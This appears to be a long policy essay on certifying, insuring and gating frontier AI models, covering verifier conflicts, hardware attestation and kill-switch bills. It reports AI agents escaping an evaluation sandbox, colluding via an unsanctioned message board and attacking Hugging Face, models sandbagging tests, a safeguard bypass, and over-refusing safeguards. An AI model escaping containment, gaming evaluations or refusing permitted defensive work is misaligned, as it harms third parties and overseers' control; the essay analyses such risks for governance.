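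Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. They could take their business to whichever agency gave the best rating, so the agencies competed to be lenient. Weil expects the same from IVOs, because developers would typically choose and pay them too.

Letting developers shop around for a verifier can lead to unsafe models being certified even if every verifier is honest. Suppose each of five verifiers has a 20% chance of missing a serious danger, and their errors are independent. A developer that could ask all five and use the most favorable answer would have a 67% chance of getting an unsafe model approved.

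The FRONTIER Act makes this harder, because an IVO's report goes straight to the government and the developer cannot hide it. A developer could still compare IVOs' methods before hiring one and choose the least strict. The bill also has no rule against replacing an IVO after a harsh report, though the regulations could add one. Very few companies spend $10 billion on AI in three years, so an IVO with two such clients might lose half its income if one left.

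The bill makes an IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model that it assessed while licensed. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, and the victim has to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. In the opening blackout, the man whose ventilator stopped could not sue an IVO that had merely been careless, and businesses that lost only property could not sue it at all.

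Some protection makes sense because few firms would examine frontier models if one mistake could make them liable for $500 billion. But Congress could provide it without granting complete immunity for carelessness. It could limit an IVO's liability to a multiple of its fees and require it to post a bond for that amount, so that the IVO would still lose some money for a bad report.

### CSIS's reply

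In a report that Fathom paid for, CSIS rejects the comparison with rating agencies, arguing that the agencies were "supervised by no one", whereas IVOs would need a public licence. It says the Connecticut and Ohio schemes also bar an IVO's staff from working for the companies they verify or owning shares in them, and that Ohio's would remove the liability presumption if a company had misled its verifier.

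Licensing the firms that certify AI models helps only if the government checks their work and is prepared to revoke the licence. The US Securities and Exchange Commission began formally recognising selected credit rating agencies in 1975, but this recognition did not keep the agencies honest. Congress gave the commission powers to register and oversee them in 2006, but that oversight came late and was weak.

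The bans on shares and employment are worthwhile, but they don't remove the conflict of interest that concerns Weil, which is that a verifier wants its client to hire it again. A rule against paying for a favourable result doesn't remove it either, because a developer can stop hiring a verifier after a harsh report without any written agreement to do so.

Officials could police verifiers without repeating every assessment, so Weil is only partly right that a government with enough expertise to police them would have little need to outsource verification. Suppose officials independently repeated one assessment in five, chosen at random, and a repeat always exposed serious leniency. A verifier that issued ten lenient reports would have only an 11% chance of escaping detection. The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, would let the Under Secretary order an assessment to reproduce earlier findings, but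 using that power would require capable staff. The federal testing centre now receives $10 million, and CSIS says the sponsors' June draft would have given it $100 million a year.

A more direct remedy would be for the government to assign each developer a verifier from the licensed pool, instead of letting developers choose, and to pay the verifier from a levy on the industry. In the example with five honest verifiers, an unsafe model's chance of approval would fall from 67% to 20%. Verifiers would no longer have a client to please, but they would also have less reason to compete on quality. The government would therefore need to give more work to those whose findings were most often confirmed when their evaluations were repeated.

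### Insurers as verifiers

Weil would have insurers assess models instead of the verifier, using either their own specialists or an independent testing firm. The government would set the minimum liability insurance that developers must carry and check that insurers could pay claims. An insurer that assessed a model too leniently would lose money when claims came in.

Supporters of independent verification organizations (IVOs) often cite Underwriters Laboratories as evidence that a certifier can stay honest when manufacturers pay for its tests. Weil replies that the laboratory built its authority while fire insurers were paying for it. Payment by manufacturers works now, he says, because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might injure, so manufacturers need a mark that buyers trust. People who buy access to an AI model are often not the ones who would suffer from a cyberattack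 or an epidemic.

Weil's argument is stronger for losses that an insurer can pay. CSIS replies that verification would supplement underwriting, which is compatible with his plan as long as the insurer hires the verifier. Licensed testing firms could do the same work under either system, but under his they would answer to a client that loses money if they miss something. CSIS suggests that California's elected insurance commissioner could encourage this without a new law by getting insurers to lower premiums or restore cover for systems verified against a recognised standard.

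For the largest losses, insurers have much the same weakness as IVOs. Weil concedes that an insurer has no more at stake in an extreme catastrophe than a paid auditor, because it could not cover the losses. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, with separate public oversight of risks that don't affect the premium. But liability imposed after a $500 billion disaster would not deter an insurer that the disaster would bankrupt anyway. Penalties would have to come earlier, for instance when an official review found an assessment false.

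Weil also expects insurers to reduce extreme risks indirectly, because better security, containment and monitoring prevent small losses as well as large ones. This is plausible for cyberattacks, which lead to many ordinary claims, but less convincing for pathogens. A model that helps with biological weapons may cause no insured losses for years, so an insurer has little reason to pay biologists to make 600 attempts at misuse.

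The government has more reason to pay for those tests and knows more about who might misuse the model. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency test models for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers before release. The review would last 30 days, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. But if the agency missed its deadline, even for lack of testers, the developer could release the model without a completed review.

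## What hardware can certify

An outside examiner wants to keep its test questions secret, and a developer wants to keep its model's weights secret. If the examiner sends its questions through the developer's paid service, the developer can read them, and they may end up in the training data of its next model. If the developer hands over the weights instead, it risks losing the most valuable thing it owns. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights just to keep its test questions private.

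Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), where two parties can combine their secrets without revealing them to each other. These chips can also show whether customers are using the model that the testers examined.

### Hashes, signatures and remote attestation

The model's fingerprint in the example certificate is a hash, which a computer can calculate from any file. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with that hash. The developer can publish the hash because nobody can work backwards from it to the weights.

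A digital signature shows who produced a message. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed this exact message, but no one can use it to sign a different message.

Remote attestation combines hashes and signatures. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives its private key from them. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so an outsider can tell a genuine chip from an imitation. When software starts in the sealed environment, the chip hashes each layer of it and signs a report listing the hashes. An auditor in another country can then check what software is running before she sends it anything secret. Her request includes a random number that must appear in the signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report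 as a new one.

The chip also encrypts everything the software holds in memory, using a temporary key that it destroys at the end. The company that owns the machine can switch it off but should not be able to read what is inside.

A list of hashes is useful only if people know what software it represents. In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, anyone can rebuild most of the software from public source code and should get the same hashes. One honest person who gets a different result can expose a substitution. The chip's lowest-level software is secret, so everyone has to trust the chip maker for that part.

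### An audit, step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, worked out a complete procedure. For the developer whose model might help an amateur make a pathogen, it would go like this:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test questions and on the code that will run and score them.
2. A sealed environment starts from published software and generates a new pair of keys. The chip signs a report containing the software's hash and the new public key.
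3. The developer and the auditor each check this report. The developer then encrypts its weights so that only the sealed environment can read them, and the auditor does the same with its tests.
4. The environment decrypts and hashes both sets of files. It runs the tests in a further enclosure, so that neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the measurements.
5. The environment releases one overall score. The chip signs a report that binds this score to the hashes of the model and the tests, and the environment publishes the report in a public log.

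The regulator has to see the tests in advance because even a set of trivial questions can be hashed, so a hash is no evidence of the tests' quality.

The log should record every audit when it starts, including those the model later fails. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one frontier developer tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and published the best score. If 27 unsafe versions each had an independent 5% chance of passing an audit by luck, the developer would have a 75% chance of at least one pass.

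Releasing only a score keeps the questions secret, but it makes the audit less useful for improving the model. In the earlier example, a developer that received only "three failures in 600" would not have known which filter to add. The auditor could reveal the failed questions, but would then have to replace them before the next audit.

### Is this the model that customers are using?

The signed audit report covers only the copy of the model the developer loaded for the tests. To link the report to the public service, Schnabl and colleagues would run the service in sealed environments too. Each environment fetches the report from the public log, hashes the weights the developer loads, and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the report. Customers get back the answer and a signed record that links their prompt, the answer, the model and its audit score.

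An insurer could make these records a condition of cover. It would buy access as an ordinary customer, send a few prompts each day, and compare the model hash in the signed records with the one on the certificate. If the developer switched to an untested model, the next daily check would fail.

This check covers only the machines that answer the insurer's prompts, so a developer could send other customers to a different model. The policy should therefore require that every customer receive a signed record, which the customer's software could check automatically. These records would still not cover a more powerful model that the developer uses only internally.

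Signed records would also give a claims adjuster independent evidence after an accident. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose operator could prove in court that the audited model had been driving.

The hash has to cover more than the weights, because the example developer's safeguards depended on a separate filter. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's confidential AI service on its Azure cloud publishes a list of the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. An insurer would also want the filters on that list.

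### Why a genuine report may still mislead

Hardware can support the claims that someone tested a particular model and that customers are using that model, but it cannot establish that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

If all 600 attempts to get help with a pathogen fail and the chip signs the result, the signed report doesn't show why they failed. The model may be unable to help, it may be able to help only in response to a kind of question that nobody asked, or it may have detected the test and deliberately underperformed.

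Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the science of evaluations is at an early stage. They think many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify even if engineers solve the security problems.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that signs a record showing that a published safety filter ran before an AI agent answered. In simulated attacks, the system's checks caught every altered filter, report and answer. But one of the filters used, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54% of the unsafe content in the paper's test. A customer could therefore receive valid proof that a filter had run even though it missed nearly half of the unsafe content.

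Secret tests make a good score more believable, because the developer cannot train its model on the answers. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models. But a model can recognise a test from its style or subject without having seen it before.

Sealed environments may also allow better tests. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that auditors could use these environments to run sophisticated evaluations without direct access to the weights. An auditor might examine the model's internal activity for signs that it was deliberately underperforming, or train a copy to bring out a hidden ability. The developer would first have to approve the auditor's code to make sure it could not leak the weights.

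Suppose an insurer estimates a 10% chance that a developer's test report is false or concerns a different model, and a 20% chance that genuine tests have missed a serious danger. A perfect certification chip would remove the first risk but not the second. It also would not settle who chooses or pays the auditor.

### Fine-tuned and published models

Fine-tuning gives a model a new hash, which shows that something has changed but not how much. Adjusting the model's tone and removing all its safeguards would each produce a hash with no resemblance to the old one.

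Some fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small module called an adapter. A checker that hashed only the original weights would find a match, even though the adapter might make the model behave quite differently. The hash must therefore cover every file that the service loads.

A chip can record how one model came from another. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that signs records of fine-tuning, evaluation and chat sessions, and it slowed common operations by less than 11%. An insurer could use such a record to trace a customer's version back to the certified model and identify the data that changed it, though the new version would still need testing.

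Some models are too large to fine-tune inside a sealed environment. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes fine-tuning them on ordinary machines, recording hashes along the way, and later recomputing parts of the work inside the sealed environment. Rechecking 50 random steps would have about a 92% chance of exposing a provider that had falsified 5% of all steps, but only a 0.5% chance if the provider had falsified one step in 10,000.

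A certificate cannot ensure that people run the certified version of a model once its weights are published. Someone who downloads the weights can hash the file to check that it matches the certified version, but they don't have to. They can run the model on an ordinary computer that produces no signed record of what it runs, and fine-tune it however they like. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that they can also remove or forge the record of where the model came from. To price cover for a release of weights, an insurer would need to know what the model can do both with its safeguards off and after someone has deliberately trained it to cause harm.

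### What the 2025 prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested their procedure on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with public weights. They used Amazon's sealed environments, called Nitro Enclaves, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests. The enclaves run on ordinary processors with limited memory, so they compressed each of the model's weights to 4 bits.

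| | Sealed, ordinary processor | Unsealed, ordinary processor | Unsealed, graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (tokens per second) | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper's summary gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but that ratio is for the unsealed processor. The sealed version costs about 48 times as much as a graphics chip, based on the prices in the table.

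A single sealed audit of a small model is cheap. If each of the 600 pathogen attempts used 1,000 tokens, the audit would cost about $35 and take almost four days, compared with 72 cents and 50 minutes on a graphics chip. The extra cost would matter far more for a service with millions of customers.

Compression is a more serious limitation, because the audited file would not be the one the developer sells. The procedure lets the chip certify that the compressed model came from the full one, but this does not show that the two behave alike. Their knowledge scores differed partly because of compression and partly because the sealed version could process only shorter texts. A model that failed to help with a pathogen when compressed might succeed at full precision.

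### What exists now

Newer graphics chips have their own sealed environments, which remove most of the slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that a large model ran about 1.5% slower on four sealed chips and 3% slower on eight. Training slowed by 10–13%, and badly configured software could lose 30–40% of its speed. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, so they have a commercial interest in the results. So does the chip maker NVIDIA, which reports similarly small slowdowns for running models.

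Model size is now the tighter limit. Eight of these chips have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory in total, so a model with a trillion weights fits if each weight takes one byte, but not if each takes two. Asad and Grunseid did not measure sealed environments that span several servers, which Trask and colleagues expect evaluations of frontier models to need.

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported the first test of this kind on a company's proprietary model. They ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from an earlier generation, on one NVIDIA chip in Google's cloud. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and they covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private questions.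 The researchers found that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than the hardware does.

Ansari's two feasibility studies from 2026 and the newer measurements suggest roughly this timetable:

| Readiness | What the hardware can do |
|---|---|
| Available now | Run a model in a sealed environment on up to eight linked graphics chips, and sign a report of the software |
| About 2–3 years | Offer sealed, attested models through the main AI companies' services |
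| Needs research | Certify every answer from a frontier model; sign evaluation results as a standard product; attest training across thousands of chips |
| Needs new or modified chips | Count a chip's calculations in a tamper-resistant way; disable a chip that has no valid licence |

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon do not offer attested models through their main AI services, and attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology. He left Azure out because he regarded it as OpenAI's service with Microsoft's controls added, so the study omits Microsoft, which already offers something close to attested models.

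He also finds that none of the evaluation services he examined signs its results cryptographically, and he estimates that the technologies that need research are roughly five to ten years away. That estimate may be too pessimistic for single audits, given the November test. His April study is already out of date on one point. He wrote that sealed environments could not yet span several graphics chips, but by June Asad and Grunseid were measuring them on eight.

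With chips that count their own calculations, a guarantor that charges a fee on each training run would no longer depend on the developer's figures. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such chips, and another four years before enough are in use. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Even with such chips, a developer could split its training among several data centres and report only some of them.

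### Breaking the seal

Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in sealed environments, including some that leak secrets and others that let an attacker interfere with the software. The makers designed these environments mainly to protect cloud customers from one another and from the cloud company's software. Chantasantitam and colleagues, like many others in the field, exclude physical attacks from their security claims.

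That exclusion matters because a frontier developer may own the building where the chips are and has a motive to cheat. Running the audit in a data centre that neither side controls would help. Certificates should also name the version of the chip's internal software and lapse when the maker finds a serious flaw in that version. Checkers can already set a minimum version and reject reports from older ones.

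Ansari argues that the hardware can be breakable, as long as cheating would cost a commercial developer more than complying, and cheating by a government would leave evidence that inspectors can find. The current technology may meet that standard for a company that would lose its insurance if it were caught. But none of the 20 methods in *Beyond Training* is adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself.

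### Who controls the keys

Every signed report requires a private key, so a scheme meant to spread trust may depend on a few companies. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses a signing key into each graphics chip during manufacture, and its own online service checks the signed reports against approved values.

The signing key is supposed to stay inside the chip, where no employee can read it. But the chip's maker decides which keys outsiders should accept as genuine. If the maker certified a key that someone held outside a chip, whether by mistake or under pressure from a government, that person could sign a report that any model had passed any test.

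*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes confidential computing services as essentially joint products of chip makers and cloud operators. Customers rely on the two not to collude. That assumption is reasonable when neither has a stake in the result, but the November test weakened it because Google had developed the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the report. Some of the model's software was also closed to inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. Half of the paper's authors work at Google, though they disclose these gaps.

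Regulators outside the United States have another reason to be cautious. O'Gara and colleagues point out that NVIDIA dominates AI chip design and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates manufacturing. An Indian regulator that accepted NVIDIA's reports would be relying on a company that has to obey American orders. Reports that only provide evidence would give the US government less power than chips it could switch off remotely, but a rival government might still refuse to believe them.

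Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several companies. Suppose each of two platforms has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. If a regulator accepts only results that both platforms confirm, the chance that someone could forge a result falls to 0.25%. But the weights and the questions are now on both platforms, so the chance that at least one could leak them rises to almost 10%, which developers would probably object to.

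The alternative is to trust a public body. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a programme in July that tests models on hidden data in its own facilities, as MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports. It covers scientific and public-safety tasks, not dangerous capabilities, but an agency could test for those the same way. The developer would have to submit its model to the government, but would not need a chip maker to vouch for the result.

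## Whether protection needs a single chokepoint

A developer can release a model even if a chip signs an accurate report that the model failed its tests. Preventing the release requires a chokepoint, a body or resource that every release must pass through. The alternative is a polycentric arrangement, in which several independent bodies make decisions.

### Which of the four jobs need one body

Victims can collect from several payers. In a coverage tower, insurers, other developers, investors and the state each provide part of the money, and if one fails, the others still owe their share. Only the state can borrow enough to cover the top layer, but it can pay the most without controlling the other payers. A single claims office would help victims, so that 1,500 people with claims from one blackout don't each have to pursue five payers.

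Several bodies also price a risk better than one. In the earlier example, averaging five insurers' estimates cut the standard deviation from $40 million to $18 million. But a developer free to choose will pay the lowest of the five prices, so somebody needs the legal authority to make it pay the average, though applying that rule takes very little judgment.

Checking works similarly. Five verifiers with different methods will find dangers that one would miss, as long as the developer can't discard the reports it dislikes.

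The power to refuse a release is harder to share among several bodies. If four bodies refuse a release and a fifth permits it, the developer can release the model unless the law gives the four refusals some effect. Refusal therefore requires one rule that binds every developer, and someone with the power to enforce it. The decision under that rule could depend on the votes of several bodies, so it doesn't require a single judge.

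### Five reviewers

How the rule counts those votes matters a great deal. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of passing an unsafe release and a 10% chance of refusing a safe one.

| Rule | Unsafe releases that pass | Safe releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One authority decides | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five approvals is enough | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five must approve | 0.9% | 0.9% |
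| Four of five must approve | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five must approve | 0.001% | 41% |

If one approval is enough, an unsafe release is blocked only when all five reviewers catch the danger, which happens 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so 41% of unsafe releases pass. If all five must approve, an unsafe release passes only when all five miss the danger, which happens 0.001% of the time (0.1⁵). Five reviewers can therefore be much worse or much better than a single authority, depending on the rule.

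The good results depend on the reviewers making independent mistakes. If all five use the same tests, they make the same mistakes, and every rule in the table lets through close to 10% of unsafe releases. If half of each reviewer's mistakes come from a blind spot that all five share, requiring all five approvals still lets through 5%. Real reviewers would probably share many blind spots, since they read the same research and hire from the same few companies, and a model that can recognise a test might fool all of them. Adding one reviewer who uses a different method therefore gives more protection than adding four who repeat the first one's work.

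Requiring unanimity is also expensive. Suppose two releases in every hundred are unsafe. Requiring five approvals instead of four would stop one more unsafe release in about 110,000 releases, and would block 32 more safe ones in every hundred. The stricter rule is worthwhile only if passing an unsafe release is about 36,000 times as bad as blocking a safe one. If a wrongly blocked release costs $100 million, an unsafe one would have to cost $3.6 trillion on average. A $500 billion disaster would not justify unanimity, but a pandemic as costly as COVID-19 would if the unsafe model had at least a 22% chance of causing it.

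### The case for one gate

A single uninsured release can cause a catastrophe. A car insurance rule that 95% of drivers obey works fairly well, because each uninsured driver can injure only a few people. But if 20 developers could each build a dangerous model, and each had an independent 5% chance of releasing it uninsured, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

Developers can also take a refused release to another approver, which produces the 41% in the table. Five separate bodies can prevent this only if they share their refusals and the law gives those refusals force, which would make them parts of a single chokepoint.

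Compulsory insurance also needs an enforcer to check that every developer has a policy, that the policy covers the model in question, and that the insurer could pay. Cassidy, Wu and Zhang found that only about half of firms complied when Shenzhen made pollution insurance compulsory. An uninsured developer about to publish its model's weights is a more serious problem than an uninsured circuit board factory.

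Soares turns to states only because he doubts that people could organise a voluntary boycott of reckless developers. He points out that states already exist and have formed alliances to control nuclear weapons. He also spent years on technical safety research that he says did not work out. He therefore wants states to enforce a worldwide halt to AI development, although he doesn't expect it to happen. His argument is based on which tools are available, and it supports an alliance of states more than an agency in one country.

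Of the proposals before Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to a pure single chokepoint. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and companies would need the department's authorisation to develop an advanced model and its approval to deploy one. The bill would also permanently ban AI that surpasses people across most fields. The Senate and House versions are both still in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

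### The case against

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects to a central regulator based on the incentives of those involved. Officials know less than the developers they oversee, so they come to rely on the developers' expertise. The developers can then shape the rules without bribing anyone. Economists call this regulatory capture.

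Ball worries at least as much about capture by other industries. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, all of whom have powerful lobbies. A central regulator would give them a "legal chokepoint" where they could press for favourable rules, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review an AI system's work. He thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly instead of leaving them to a supposedly technical agency.

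He also doubts that an agency could keep up. Government offices are slow to adopt new technology, and Congress underfunds even the work it supports. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties back those controls, yet the bureau has too little money and outdated computers. He asks why people who distrust monopolies elsewhere assume regulation has to be one.

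These are good reasons not to give one agency general power over AI. They count for less against an agency that can refuse a model only if it might kill dozens of people, because a lawyers' lobby could do little with that power. Ball's own plan also has a gap where a catastrophe is most likely. Developers would choose whether to join a private certification scheme, and those that joined would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. A reckless developer could stay out. A government office would still have to authorise and supervise the private certifiers, and Congress could underfund that office as well. (Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which promotes such schemes, when he wrote the paper.)

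Any law that requires review before release has to specify what happens when reviewers run out of time. Gottheimer's bill would let the release go ahead, so an understaffed agency could let dangerous models through. Sanders and Casar's bill would instead pause advanced development until the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, so a Congress that refused to fund the department would in effect ban new frontier models.

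### Eighteen days in June

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models shows how a government can use a chokepoint when no rules govern its use. As Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter arrived late on a Friday afternoon. It banned foreign access to the models, even for Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

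The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it probably used a letter that can impose an export licence requirement immediately, without notice or public comment. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips, but never to control access to a model. It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow bypass that revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. An independent test before the order might have settled this. Without one, outsiders can't tell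 whether the gate blocked a dangerous model or an acceptable one.

The government let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which five senators signed. On 26 June, OpenAI also limited access to its newest model after talks with the administration. Once the government has shut off one company's model, it may not need a written order to get another company to restrict its own.

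The order also affected people using the models for defence. Allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argues that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders and helped Chinese competitors. The senators point out that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, though the rise may have had other causes.

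A single chokepoint can also let dangerous releases through if the person in charge doesn't believe in the danger. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that President Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". An administration with that view might never refuse a release on grounds of extinction risk, even if the law allowed it to. With several independent reviewers, the decision would depend less on one official's opinion.

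The June episode is therefore strong evidence against discretion without published standards, but weaker evidence against having a gate at all, because the US government evidently already has one and would keep it if Congress did nothing.

### What happened when tankers lost their cover

Insurance has worked as a chokepoint in shipping. Tankers need liability cover for oil spills, and many ports won't admit them without an insurance certificate. A small group of mutual insurers, the International Group of Protection and Indemnity (P&I) Clubs, provides liability cover for about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. The clubs share large claims and buy reinsurance together, much of it in Europe.

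In July 2012 the European Union barred its insurers and reinsurers from covering ships that carried Iranian oil. Iran's exports fell from 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.5 million in 2012, according to the US Energy Information Administration. The insurance ban was not the only cause, because the EU also stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States was penalising banks that handled the payments. But the ban hampered buyers in Asia who still wanted the oil. Japan's parliament had to authorise a government guarantee of up to about $7.6 billion per tanker, and India let its state-owned insurers provide limited cover.

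The clubs stopped insuring Iranian oil because governments ordered them to, not because they judged it too risky. The order had such wide effects because so much of the world's marine reinsurance was in Europe. Japan's response also shows that a state guarantee can let an activity continue after private insurers have stopped covering it. If American insurers refused to cover a dangerous model, a government that wanted the model could guarantee it instead.

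Western governments tried a similar method on Russia in December 2022, barring their insurers from covering tankers of Russian crude sold above a set price, at first $60 a barrel. Sellers responded by assembling a "shadow fleet" of hundreds of mostly old tankers with obscure owners and insurers that outsiders could not easily check. By 2024 it was carrying most of Russia's seaborne crude. Iran used similar ships to raise its oil exports back above a million barrels a day, nearly all of them to China.

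Some of these tankers had insurance documents but no real cover. Norwegian authorities acted against Ro Marine, an unlicensed company that had sold insurance documents to shadow-fleet ships. When the *Pablo*, a 27-year-old tanker that had carried Iranian oil, exploded off Malaysia in May 2023, it had no known insurer to pay for removing the wreck.

The chokepoint therefore worked best at first and weakened as traders found ways around it. The ships that escaped it were also among the most likely to have an accident and the least able to pay for the damage. Refusing to insure a dangerous AI model could similarly push its developer to move to a country that doesn't require cover or to publish the weights anonymously. Refusal would still be useful if it delayed the release and gave power companies a few months to patch their systems.

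A frontier developer would find it harder than a tanker owner to evade a gate during training, because it needs enormous data centres that are difficult to hide. Once the weights are published, evasion is easier than it is for a tanker, which has to enter a port to deliver its oil, because anyone can copy the file without passing an inspector.

### Weights published abroad

Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen. American insurers and verifiers have no leverage over the company, because it doesn't need an American policy or certificate. An American court could order damages but might find few assets to seize. The US government couldn't block the release, and people in the United States could download the model the same day.

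The government could use American cloud companies as a chokepoint. It could forbid them to host the model, or require anyone selling access to it to carry insurance. This would reduce accidents among businesses that obey the law, but it would do little to stop someone who wants to cause harm and has enough computers to run the model himself.

The text of the FRONTIER Act that the U.S. House received in July has the same limit. An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with them. It would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But a stranger who downloaded the weights and ran them alone probably wouldn't be acting in concert with the developer, and officials might not know he had them.

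California's government acknowledges this problem in a November report that proposes emergency powers to halt models. In it, the government concedes that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable, according to Al Bayan's Arabic-language news story *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

Blocking foreign models could also deprive defenders of useful tools. The senators' letter says that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because the safeguards on American frontier models made them refuse too much of the work. The Chinese model had open weights, according to CyberScoop. This is only one case, but keeping that model out of the country would have taken a tool from Hugging Face without hindering the attack.

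Compensating victims is the only job a purely national arrangement could still do well here. A public fund could pay Americans injured by a foreign model, though it would have collected no fee from the developer. To influence the release itself, the United States would need China's cooperation, which leads back to Soares's alliance of states.

### A breach before any release

The July attack on Hugging Face began inside OpenAI, during an evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced cyberattacks. Without being told to, the models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's network. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Those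 agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

A review at release would have made no difference, because the model had not been released. The evaluation was the kind of test that a release review relies on, so a law that required more tests for dangerous abilities without setting containment standards could make such accidents more common.

Several independent bodies could have helped earlier. An insurer whose policy covered internal use could have made secure test environments a condition of cover. A verifier could have inspected the isolation between agents. Under a reporting rule, other developers could have learned what to look for. None of these measures needs a single authority, though all of them depend on the developer letting outsiders see its internal work.

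Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. But the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast. Either limit would seem to exclude the breach. Representative Suhas Subramanyam has pushed to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

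The FRONTIER Act as introduced applies to internal use. A large developer's published safety framework would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict that use only over an imminent catastrophic risk. The agents stole nothing from Hugging Face, so the Secretary would have had to argue that the same agents might soon do more than $1 billion of damage or injure more than 50 people. That argument might have been reasonable after the breach, but the government would probably have had little evidence for it beforehand.

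### Powers to halt a model

"Kill switch" can refer to any of several powers. Frazier (2026) complains in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who may use the switch, what it turns off and when its use is justified. The four main federal proposals differ on these questions.

| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Internal use | Status in early December 2026 |
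|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Commerce Secretary, with later court review | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Covered | House bill under revision |
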